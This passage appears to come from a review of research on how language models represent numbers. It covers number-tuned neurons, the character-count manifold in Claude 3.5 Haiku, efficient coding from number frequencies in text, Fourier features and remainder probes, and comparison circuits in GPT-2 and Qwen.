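A number line can also depend on different kinds of neuron. A monotonic neuron becomes steadily more or less active as the number grows. A neuron with a bell-shaped response is most active at one number and less active for numbers on either side, like number neurons in monkeys and people.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for both kinds in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for each number from 1 to 40. Every model had neurons that followed magnitude closely. Each model's best neuron had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with the number, measured on numbers not used to select it.

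The kind of neuron they found depended on how they searched. When they selected neurons by their linear correlation with the number, none were bell-shaped. This was unavoidable, because a neuron that peaks halfway through the range and falls equally on both sides has a linear correlation of zero. They then selected the 30 neurons in each model that best fitted a quadratic curve, which can rise and then fall. The share of these that were bell-shaped was highest in Llama-3.1-70B (43%) and Mistral-Small-24B (40%). Five of the seven Qwen models had none among their top 30, although every model had some elsewhere.

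Wu and colleagues counted a neuron as bell-shaped if a quadratic curve fitted to its activity peaked between 5 and 36 and explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line did. A neuron whose activity follows the logarithm of the number narrowly fails this test, because its best quadratic curve peaks at 34 but explains only 12 points more than a straight line. A neuron whose activity rises more sharply and then levels off could pass, even though its activity never declines.

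The range from 1 to 40 also makes it hard to distinguish a bell-shaped response from part of a wave. A neuron that follows sin(2πn/100) peaks at 25 and falls on either side, so it would count as bell-shaped. But it would peak again at 125 and 225, unlike a neuron tuned to numbers around 25. Testing numbers up to a few hundred would show which neurons belong to a number line and which to a circle of period 100.

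The researchers also compared how each bell-shaped neuron responded to digits and to number words, such as "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In the Qwen models, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, which peaked near 18, had a correlation of 0.96. Some neurons therefore respond to the number itself and not just to its digits, but the agreement is only partial. The researchers did not test whether the curves are wider for larger numbers, or whether switching these neurons off affects the models' answers.

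### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of tuning that widens with number. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text. The researchers gave the model prose with a fixed maximum line width, from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability. This requires counting the characters since the last break, even though the model reads tokens of varying lengths.

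Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track this count. Each is active over a range of values, and the ranges overlap, so usually two are active at once. For example, one responds to about 35 to 55 characters and another to about 45 to 65. The ranges widen at higher counts, which the researchers compare with how animals represent number.

The comparison with the scalar model of number sense holds only in part. Under that model, a range 20 wide around 45 should be about 24 wide around 55. The two ranges above are equally wide, though they are only rough figures. The researchers show that the ranges widen but do not give a formula for how fast. A simpler process could also widen them. If the model adds up token lengths and makes a small independent error on each, the total error grows with the square root of the count. Four times as many characters would then double the width of the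 range, whereas Weber's law would quadruple it.

The average hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variation in the count after layer 1. This doesn't show that the number line is straight, since a linear probe can read such a curve well as long as the count increases steadily in one direction.

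Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, a straight line would force the model to crowd 150 positions together or use very long vectors for the highest counts, while a curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct without either problem. Second, the model can usefully rotate a curve but not a straight line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each point lines up with a slightly larger value on the curve for line width. These heads respond most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its maximum width.

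The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. The researchers took a prompt with 42 characters on the current line and replaced the average hidden state for 42 with the average for another count. This changed whether the model ended the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions that contain the curve. Removing those dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

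The curve also resembles a set of circles. It ripples because the model packs many positions into a few dimensions, and sine and cosine waves describe that arrangement well. They explained at most 10% less of the variation than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as any set of that size can. The difference is partly because the waves can't represent the widening. Researchers can therefore find a line in this curve with a probe and a set of waves with Fourier analysis.

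A character count is a running total, so it is closer to a number of dots than to a written number such as 42. Bassi and Tomar's results suggest that models may represent the two differently. In two Gemma models and a Qwen model, the depth of nested brackets lay almost entirely along one dimension. They also averaged the hidden states for written numbers from web pages by order of magnitude. The first principal component explained only 40 to 62% of the variation between these averages and did not put them in a clear order. In the Gemma models, none of the 20 features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily.

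This conflicts with the orderly lines that AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli found, but they used short, repetitive prompts, whereas a number on a web page may be a year, a price or part of an address. The probes of Yuchi and colleagues were also much less accurate on scientific papers than on artificial prompts. A clear number line in a controlled prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how models represent the numbers they usually read.

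## Why models develop these number codes: training text, tokenizers and architecture

Language models learn about numbers mostly from text people write, where small numbers are much more common than large ones. This could explain why models represent numbers on a compressed line. People also write numbers in base 10, which could explain why models represent them on circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Researchers have tested the base-10 explanation by retraining models on altered text and in other bases, but they have only correlations to support the explanation based on how common numbers are.

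### Giving common numbers more room

Efficient coding is the idea that a system with limited resolution should spend most of it on the inputs it meets most often. It comes from research on the senses, and Wu and colleagues give a short derivation for numbers. Suppose a system places each number n at a position φ(n) on a line of length 1 and reads positions with a fixed amount of noise, σ. Let p(n) be the share of all number occurrences that are n, and φ′(n) the length of line that n receives. The number of positions the system can tell apart near n is proportional to φ′(n)/σ. If the system benefits from the logarithm of this number, weighted by how often n occurs, the best line maximises:

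Σ p(n) log(φ′(n)/σ), where the lengths φ′(n) add up to 1

Giving n slightly more length raises the total at a rate of p(n)/φ′(n). At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every number, because otherwise moving some length from one number to another would increase the total. Each number therefore gets a share of the line equal to its share of occurrences. If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, the sum of the shares up to n is roughly proportional to ln n, so the line is logarithmic.

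Different frequencies produce lines with different spacing. The table shows the results of the rule for a line with 1 at position 0 and 1,000 at position 1. The last column gives the index that AlQuabeh and colleagues used, which is 10 for an evenly spaced line and 1 for a logarithmic one.

| Frequency proportional to | Position of 10 | Position of 100 | Scaling index |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
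| 1/n^0.77 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| 1/n | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1/n² | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The result also depends on the goal the line is optimized for. If the goal were to minimize average squared error, each number's share of the line would be proportional to the cube root of its frequency. Frequencies of 1/n would then put n at a position proportional to about n^0.67, which is much less compressed. A language model is trained to predict the next token rather than to distinguish positions on a line, and it can spread a number over thousands of values. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the derivation as describing an ideal code that real models follow only partly.

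### How often numbers appear in text

In *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, Dehaene and Mehler (1992) found that number words in seven languages become rarer as the numbers grow, with local peaks at numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. They considered sampling errors, notation and the environment as causes, but concluded that most of the pattern comes from how people mentally represent numbers, using a compressed scale for magnitude and certain numbers as reference points.

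In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) repeated the count for the numbers 1 to 99 in Google Books, in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n². Multiples of 10 were at least ten times as common as their neighbours, with smaller peaks at multiples of 5, 3 and 2, but none at multiples of 7. In every language 24 was more common than 26, although both names are made of equally ordinary words in English, for example. Pajot and colleagues suggest that people build number concepts by adding and multiplying smaller numbers, which makes 24 (4 × 6) simpler than 26 (2 × 13).

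Rounding explains most of the peaks at multiples of 10. Numbers ending in 0 or 5 were about 1.5 times as common after "about" as after "exactly", after Pajot and colleagues adjusted for the overall frequency of the two phrases. Their final model assumes that people sometimes replace a number with a multiple of 10 that is close to it on a logarithmic scale, with a Weber fraction of 0.15. The model explained 96% of the variation in English. Its logarithmic scale comes from research on dots, so the good fit doesn't rule out other scales.

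Cacioli counted numbers written as digits rather than words, finding 6,046,515 mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Frequency fell as 1/n^0.77, much more slowly than the 1/n² found in books, perhaps because web pages contain many dates, prices and scores, or because the count covered a wider range of numbers. The 1/n of the textbook derivation lies between the two measurements.

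Cacioli argues that any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 leads to roughly logarithmic compression. But under the derivation above, an exponent of 0.77 gives a line on which positions grow as n^0.23, while the best fit to the models' hidden states was close to n^0.01. The models therefore seem more compressed than these counts predict, unless the fit had reached its lowest allowed value. Cacioli suggests that models compress more than people because they have no limits on energy or firing rates. But σ has no effect on the best spacing in the derivation, so less noise should make the line sharper without compressing it further. Cacioli also suggests that models compress more because numbers have to share the model's vectors with everything else it represents.

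A comparison across models gives more direct evidence. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appears in four documented training collections. They used principal component analysis to measure how compressed the number line was in nine models trained on those collections. Models had less compressed number lines when large numbers were relatively more common in their training text, as efficient coding predicts. Models with less compressed lines also compared numbers more accurately.

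Nine models trained on four collections provide only four frequency distributions, and models from different projects usually also differ in tokenizer, size and training. Awad and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and so does Cacioli. A proper test would train the same model several times on text that differs only in how often large numbers appear.

### A spike without a readable remainder

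Researchers have run such experiments for circles. Fu and colleagues first showed that Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 are common. The spikes appear in transformers, in newer alternatives such as Mamba, and in the word vectors of GloVe and fastText. They also appear without a model, in a list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text. Rounding can account for the spikes in this list, because the counts jump at every multiple of 10.

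A probe for the remainder separates these cases. Fu and colleagues score it with Cohen's kappa, which removes the effect of guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

One study trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. A probe identified the last digit correctly 87% of the time in the transformer (a kappa of 85). Kappa was 78 in Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network. The probe did no better than chance on the LSTM and the list of frequencies.

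Their Theorem 1 explains how this can happen. Let Φ be the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics, the shorter waves that also repeat every T numbers. The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ is zero, no linear probe can read n mod T better than chance.
- However large Φ is, there are embeddings from which no linear probe can read n mod T more than slightly better than chance.

The first part is true of the logistic regression probes that Fu and colleagues used, but not of every possible linear rule. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, while the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so Φ is zero for T = 2, yet a cut at zero correctly sorts four of the six numbers into even and odd. Logistic regression would not find this cut, because when the averages are equal its best fit ignores the embedding.

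The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single value:

e(n) = A r + B m

Here r is the remainder and m is the number of complete blocks of T below n. For 37 and T = 10, r is 7 and m is 3. A moves numbers with different last digits apart, while B spreads out numbers that share a last digit. With A = 5 and the numbers from 0 to 999:

| B | 37 | 47 | 38 | Best possible accuracy for the last digit |
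|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 35.09 | 35.12 | 40.09 | 100% |
| 1 | 38 | 39 | 43 | 14.5% |
| 31 | 128 | 159 | 133 | 10.9% |

In the first row, numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so a probe can separate them. In the second row, the groups overlap, and 87 lands on the same point as 38. B adds the same amount to the average of every group, so the averages stay 5 apart. The Fourier power at period 10 depends only on these averages and is the same in all three rows.

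A spike has to stand out from neighbouring frequencies, so high power alone is not enough. With B = 50, the formula becomes e(n) = 5n, an evenly spaced number line. It has as much power at period 10 as the other examples, but no spike, because the neighbouring frequencies are just as strong. With B = 1, the power at period 10 is about 2,500 times that of its neighbours and the probe still fails, so the warning applies to real spikes too.

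### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues then retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text. In some versions they limited how many numbers or tokens the model could process together, and in others they replaced the numbers but left the words unchanged.

| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Only 64 tokens visible together | 72 |
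| One number visible at a time | 45 |
| Only two tokens visible together | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

The spikes hardly changed in any version, including the last, where frequency is the only information left about a number. Frequencies alone can therefore produce spikes, but a model needs to see numbers in context to make the last digit readable. Both the surrounding words and the other numbers help. The model reached 45 when it saw one number at a time and could learn only from words, and 29 when the numbers came from other documents and it could learn only from number sequences.

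Fu and colleagues don't identify which phrases provide the information. Phrases that signal rounding are one possibility, since a number after "about" is more likely to end in 0 or 5. Rounding would not help a model distinguish 3 from 7, so other patterns must contribute.

The original transformer's scores suggest that it had learned ten groups of numbers, one for each last digit, better than a circle of period 5. Its probe identified the last digit 87% of the time but the remainder on division by 5 only 71% of the time, even though the last digit determines that remainder. To read the remainder directly, a linear probe must put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, which is easy if the two groups are close together, as they would be on a strong circle of period 5.

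Probes for the remainder on division by 3, 7 and 9 performed near chance in these small models. Among larger pretrained models, the probe for 3 was almost perfect in Mamba-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, while the probe for 7 worked only in DeepSeek-V3. Number frequencies in text follow a similar pattern, peaking at multiples of 3 but not of 7. No one has tested whether these peaks help models learn remainders.

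Readable remainders may also help with arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of the models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one previously trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the second model's training also lacked everything else the original text conveys about numbers, including their size, so the remainders may not explain the difference.

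### Architecture and optimizer

The LSTM failed with both 4 and 12 layers, so depth did not explain the failure. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised kappa to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit. Standard transformers already have these connections. The original LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the frequency list, which suggests that its embeddings had captured little about numbers beyond how common they are.

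The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the parameters, matters less. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, the usual choice, with the newer Muon. Muon raised kappa for the last digit from 72 to 85 in the transformer and from 70 to 78 in Gated DeltaNet, but lowered it from 80 to 77 in Mamba-2. The spikes were nearly identical with both optimizers.

### Sums that wrap around at 1,000

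A model can also acquire circles from arithmetic, without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits. To add 347,512 and 231,905, such a model must produce two tokens:

- 512 + 905 = 1,417, so the last token is 417 and 1 carries over
- 347 + 231 + 1 = 579, so the first token is 579

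The last token of the answer is the sum of the last tokens of the two numbers being added, modulo 1,000. The first token is calculated the same way from the first tokens, plus any carry. Small networks trained on modular addition like this often learn to represent numbers as points on circles. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit this task because they all divide 1,000. The models also used the same vectors to read numbers and to score answers, so training them to produce the right token directly shaped the embeddings.

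On sums of numbers with up to nine digits, both optimizers produced sharp spikes and almost perfect probes for 2, 5 and 10. When sums stayed below 1,000, every number was a single token and nothing wrapped around. The spikes then varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, only one of two runs learned to answer new sums.

The short sums were also far less varied. There were only about 500,000 different problems, and the models saw each one roughly 1,000 times. Another experiment used six-digit sums throughout and changed only the tokenizer. Three-digit tokens again produced spikes and readable remainders, while a tokenizer that made most six-digit numbers single tokens produced neither. But with up to a million number tokens, a model sees each one rarely, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrapping around either.

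Wrapping around makes a circular code more likely but doesn't require one, since a model could add along a line and subtract 1,000 whenever the total is too large. Even so, all the models trained on nine-digit sums developed the periodic code.

The periods depend on the base in which the numbers are written. On six-digit addition in base 15, the probes could recover remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16 the probes did no better than chance, and the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders for 3 and 5 together determine the remainder for 15, just as those for 2 and 5 determine the last digit in base 10. Sixteen can't be split this way because its factors are all powers of 2. The theorem can explain why a model would favour certain short periods, but not why the network that Nanda and colleagues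 studied learned clear circles for addition modulo 113, which is prime and can't be split either.

### Why co-occurrence produces waves

The altered texts show what information a model needs, but not why that information takes the form of waves. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) gives a mathematical reason, using months, years and US states. It starts from word embeddings, in which words have similar vectors if they appear near each other more often than their separate frequencies predict.

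In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so March and May appear together about as often as June and August. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes how often they appear together. In a table of these co-occurrences, each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the end wrapping round to the start. The basic patterns of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Word embeddings capture the strongest of these patterns, which places the months on circles.

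Co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance, which also determines the size of each circle. If the year has length 2 and σ is the distance over which co-occurrence fades, the wave that repeats k times a year has an amplitude proportional to:

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²))

With σ = 1, the yearly circle is about twice the size of the half-yearly one, so the first two principal components show a simple circle and later ones show smaller ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, also with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them.

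The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed all information about which months appear together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and how often each month appears with them was enough to recover the order. A model can therefore learn an ordered code for a set of words even if those words never appear together in its training text. This may help explain why the last digit remained partly readable when Fu and colleagues' transformer had access to only one number at a time.

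Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as another open sequence but did not test them. If co-occurrence depended only on the difference between two numbers, the theory would predict waves that are strongest at long periods and weaken smoothly as the period shortens, with no spike at 10. A spike would require numbers with the same last digit to appear together, or near the same words, unusually often. Lists such as "20, 30, 40" would have this effect.

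The theory could also explain compression. Rinaldi and Marelli found that the use of number words depends on ratio, so the symmetry holds on a logarithmic scale. Embeddings built from such text would place numbers along a curve ordered by log n. This explanation is separate from efficient coding, because the calculation corrects for how common each word is. The theory can't explain every spike, however, since spikes remained when Fu and colleagues removed all co-occurrence between numbers and their context.

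### How alien is a base-10 code?

A circle of period 5 gets its period from human habits, though it looks alien beside the human mental number line. People chose base 10, probably because they have ten fingers, and they round to multiples of 5 and 10. Models trained on base 15 learn different periods. The five circles in Nanda and colleagues' network are alien in a stronger sense, because their periods have nothing to do with how people write.

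Models learn from human-written text both the notation for numbers and the habits of those who use it, but the way they store remainders may be their own. People who read the same numerals show a distance effect that a circle of period 10 can't produce.

The same reasoning weakens any argument based on a model's compressed number line. Fu and colleagues compare the spread of Fourier features across models to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals develop similar traits because they face similar conditions. Inheritance may be a better comparison for the similarity between people and models. If Dehaene and Mehler are right, the text already reflects people's compressed number line, so a model could acquire the compression without the needs or limits that produced it in people.

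### What people have besides text

Most theories of number trace the human number line to the approximate number system. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* notes that five-year-olds with no schooling can compare large sets of things they see or hear. *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication* describes evidence that Munduruku speakers, who have few number words, judge quantities in line with Weber's law. Neither group could have learned this ability from written numerals. By contrast, a model trained only on text learns number symbols without ever having seen or counted objects.

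Natural scenes also contain small groups of objects more often than large ones. Long and Odic (2025), in *Evidence for a Low Number Prior in Children's Intuitive Number Sense*, asked 80 children aged five to eight and 20 adults to compare quantities when one side was partly hidden by visual noise. Both groups were biased towards small numbers, and the bias did not grow with age. Efficient coding could therefore produce a compressed number line in people through visual experience, as it could in models through training text.

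Symbols may still shape how adults handle digits. Anceresi and colleagues argue that small differences in how people use digits and number words partly explain why they respond to the two differently, and that efficient coding therefore applies to language as well as to the senses. The Discrete Semantic System account holds that people handle digits through learned associations. If so, models share one source of people's behaviour with digits, although they lack the source of people's sense of quantity.

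Human precision also adapts to the task. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people became less precise when the numbers could come from a wider range, as expected if they were spreading a limited resource over that range. A logarithmic scale fitted their estimates of quantity much better than a linear one, but neither scale clearly fitted better when they compared quantities. A model's embeddings don't change with the range of numbers in a prompt. Its hidden states could adapt, but none of the studies of training text tested whether they do.

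## How a model decides which of two numbers is larger, 2023 to 2026

Psychologists inferred the mental number line mainly from comparison tasks, so a mechanism shared by people and models should be easiest to recognise in those tasks. A model that used such a line would place both numbers on an ordered scale and base its answer on the difference between their positions. It would make more errors, or be less confident, when the two numbers were close.

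### Years after 1732

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make sense. Across 10,000 sentences, the total probability of the valid years was on average 82 percentage points higher than that of the invalid ones.

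Probability rose abruptly at the start year, and the year just after it was 6 percentage points more likely than the year just before it. GPT-2 put most of its probability on the first 15 to 20 valid years, so 6 points is about as much as each could receive if they shared it evenly. On a blurred number line, the years on either side of the start year would have had similar probabilities.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave one part of the model at a time input from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. They found that a few attention heads copy the start year to the last token, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its performance when only these parts received the real start year.

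No single neuron can produce the right pattern, because each neuron always raises the scores for the same years and lowers them for the same others, and its activity changes only the size of the effect. But Hanna and colleagues found that the combined effects of the ten most important of layer 10's 3,072 neurons roughly matched the pattern. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes features in the same layer that respond most to particular start years, raising the scores for later years and lowering them for earlier ones.

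Using principal component analysis, Hanna and colleagues found that the inputs to these MLPs were arranged in order of start year, which looks like a number line the model could use. But removing the dimensions that contained this order barely affected the model's performance. When they erased all the start-year information that a linear probe could read from the attention heads' output, the margin fell only from 82 points to 65. They therefore could not show that GPT-2 relies on the ordered arrangement.

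GPT-2's ability to compare years was also narrow. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it used the same parts of the network and still wrongly favoured years after 32. After "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeated 32.

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, had more success linking an ordered direction to a model's answers. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B which of two famous people was born first. They then found the direction that best tracked birth years and shifted the second person's hidden state along it. In roughly the first half of the layers, this changed more answers than a shift in a random direction did. But they counted every changed answer, even if the shift should have made the original answer more certain. The test therefore shows that the direction affects the answers, but not how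 the models use it.

### From two numbers to one answer

Hindupur and colleagues traced the whole process in Qwen2.5-7B. They used prompts such as "The maximum of 70 and 55 is", preceded by one solved example. The model was right on all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. For 70 and 55, it works as follows:

1. By layer 13, the hidden state at 70 encodes its size as a position along one direction. The hidden state at 55 does the same along a different direction.
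2. One attention head in layer 14 copies the position of 70 to the token for 55. This head attends to the first number whatever its value.
3. The model adds the two positions together, which gives a single point on a plane.
4. Neurons in layer 14's MLP respond to limited parts of the plane. Some detect that the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare them within a range.
5. Neurons in layer 15's MLP combine these local results and write the answer, "first" or "second", along one direction.
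6. Later layers use this answer to pick the number from the prompt.

The point in the third step is:

x = f₁(a) v₁ + f₂(b) v₂

Here a and b are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are directions about 95 degrees apart, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that generally rise with the number. A straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which a is larger from those in which b is larger.

Qwen uses straight directions, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates a curve when it checks a character count against the line width.

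The functions f₁ and f₂ are not straight lines. Hindupur and colleagues drew logarithmic curves through the positions, but they did not test whether the curves fit better than even spacing. If the positions are compressed, 90 and 91 lie much closer together than 10 and 11. Neurons that work on limited ranges could make up for this by being more sensitive where the numbers are closer together, but the study did not measure sensitivity in different ranges.

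### Why the model answers 3

These steps explain why Qwen answers 3 when researchers copy the size of 60 into its comparison of 3 and 10. The point on the plane moves to where it would be for 60 and 10, so the later neurons signal that the first number is larger. The model then takes the first number from its prompt, which is 3.

The actual tests used two-digit numbers. For example, Qwen answered 33 to "33 and 55" after the researchers copied in the size of 70. The table shows how often such changes made the model give the first digit of the predicted wrong answer, over 400 examples:

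| Part copied | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| First number's direction, at its own token | 94.0% | not tested |
| First number's direction, as copied by the attention head | 46.0% | 0% |
| Second number's direction | 0% | 79.0% |
| Both directions, copied separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The whole plane | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| The answer's direction in layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

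Copying both directions separately works nearly as well as copying the plane, which supports the idea that the model simply adds them. The researchers found the answer's direction using changes to the first number, but it worked much less well for changes to the second.

It is harder to explain why copying the entire hidden state at the first number changed the answer as predicted only 7% of the time, since that state includes the direction that worked 94% of the time. Something else in the state must counteract the change. The researchers found this direction by training it to change the answer, and such training can exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. They acknowledge this risk and cite the attention head and neurons they identified as independent support.

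Copying the entire state at the second number almost always produced the right first digit, but the last digit was often wrong. When the researchers copied the state for 70 into "55 and 33", the model answered 30, with the 3 from 33 and the 0 from 70. The state therefore encodes the last digit as well as the number's size.

Of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs, 12 do much of the comparing, six in each MLP. When the researchers held these 12 at their original activity, changing the plane had much less effect on the answer. They do not claim that Qwen needs these neurons, because other parts of a model can sometimes take over their role.

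### Three numbers

When given three numbers, Qwen appears to store, at each number after the first, whether that number is the largest so far. For 20, 70 and 45, it stores "yes" at 70 and "no" at 45. An attention head in layer 20 then moves this information to the last token, where the hidden state encodes which position holds the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model finds the most recent "yes", but they did not test this step.

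The comparison at the third number again uses one direction for each number and neurons that cover limited ranges. The evidence is weaker than for pairs because the changes rarely altered the answer, so the researchers had to measure shifts in the scores of the possible answers.

In all these tests, the numbers had different first digits and were at least 10 apart. A model could compare such numbers by their tens digits alone, so the tests don't show how Qwen decides between 37 and 38. The researchers used three-digit numbers only to check how the model represents each number. They also studied only one model and one task, finding the maximum.

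### Centimetres and metres

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m requires more than comparing 110 with 1.2. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave such questions to seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how close each pair was by adding two logarithms (base 10), one for the ratio of the numbers and one for the ratio of the units:

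| Comparison | Numbers | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m and 20 cm | 1.18 | 2.00 | 3.18 |
| 110 cm and 5 m | 1.34 | −2.00 | −0.66 |
| 110 cm and 1.2 m | 1.96 | −2.00 | −0.04 |

The sum is the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities, so it is positive when the first is larger and close to zero when they are nearly equal. In every model, accuracy was high when the sum was far from zero and fell sharply close to zero, which is a ratio effect.

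A model could produce this effect by converting both quantities to a common scale and comparing them imprecisely, or by weighing two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. Sasaki and colleagues tested how well each account predicted the strength of Qwen3-4B's preference between metric lengths. Over all pairs, the common-scale account explained 69% of the variation and the two-cue account explained 82%. For pairs with a ratio below about 1.6, the common-scale account explained only 2% and the two-cue account 76%.

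When two such close lengths are in different units, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit. The rough cues could therefore predict the model's preferences well simply because the model tends to choose the larger unit, or the larger number, whatever the exact lengths are. The numbers "110" and "1.2" might mislead a person in a similar way, just as irrelevant final digits can slow people's comparisons of two-digit numbers.

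Experiments that changed the model's hidden states also supported the use of rough cues. Changes based on the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units steered the answers more reliably than changes based on the two converted quantities. Sasaki and colleagues do not rule out that the models also convert units exactly. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B often converted the units correctly when they let it write out its working.

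### 5.7 × 10² or 580?

Models can also struggle when only the notation differs. Yuchi and colleagues asked models to compare an ordinary number with one in scientific notation, giving them one solved example. They also trained a linear probe to read the larger number from the hidden state at the end of the question. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes. With mixed notation, the results for four of the seven open models were:

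| Model | Model's answers correct | Probe correct | Model's answers correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that models encode more about numbers than they can express in their answers. But the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the model saw only one example. After fine-tuning on the same comparisons, the seven models averaged 91.6%, which means that much of the gap between the probe and the models' answers comes from this difference in training. Some models also performed the wrong task. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94.2% without fine-tuning.

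The researchers then fine-tuned the models, also rewarding hidden states from which the probe could read the answer. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse. This suggests that a clearer internal comparison helps a model answer, but the researchers did not test this by changing hidden states while the model was answering.

The probes also offer evidence of a difference signal. A probe could predict the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers from the final hidden state. This was more accurate than using a probe to estimate each number separately and comparing the estimates, which did no better than guessing when the ratio was below about 1.15. The final state seems to contain a comparison, and not just two separate sizes. However, a probe trained directly on the ratio would have some advantage even if the state contained only the two sizes.

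Accuracy depended on the ratio between the two numbers here too. Even with five solved examples, the small models did little better than guessing when the ratio was below about 1.07. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got 75 to 85% of these pairs right.

### How this compares with human comparison

Qwen's method broadly resembles the standard models of human comparison, because both depend on the difference between two magnitudes. When Hindupur and colleagues moved the point around the plane, the probability that Qwen chose the first number depended mainly on the point's distance from the dividing line. If Qwen's positions are logarithmic and equally weighted, that distance is proportional to ln a − ln b, the quantity that determines errors in the logarithmic model of human comparison.

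The neurons that detect ranges also loosely resemble the "small" and "large" labels in Banks and colleagues' account of human comparison.

The similarity between the model and people is least certain for noise. A person's internal magnitude for a number varies from one occasion to the next, but Qwen's hidden state for the first number is the same every time it reads the same prompt. That state also can't depend on the second number, which comes later. Once the attention head has copied the first number across, the same number can take different positions. Its value explains 87% of the variation in position, and the rest depends on the second number. Scalar variability would require this spread to grow with the size of the first number, but Hindupur and colleagues do not report whether it does.

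Qwen also has no response times to compare with people's. In the diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so small differences take longer to judge. Qwen uses the same number of layers for every comparison. Hindupur and colleagues did not examine whether the gap between the scores of its two possible answers varies with the distance or ratio between the numbers. Qwen made no mistakes on two-digit pairs, so there are no errors to check for a distance or ratio effect either.

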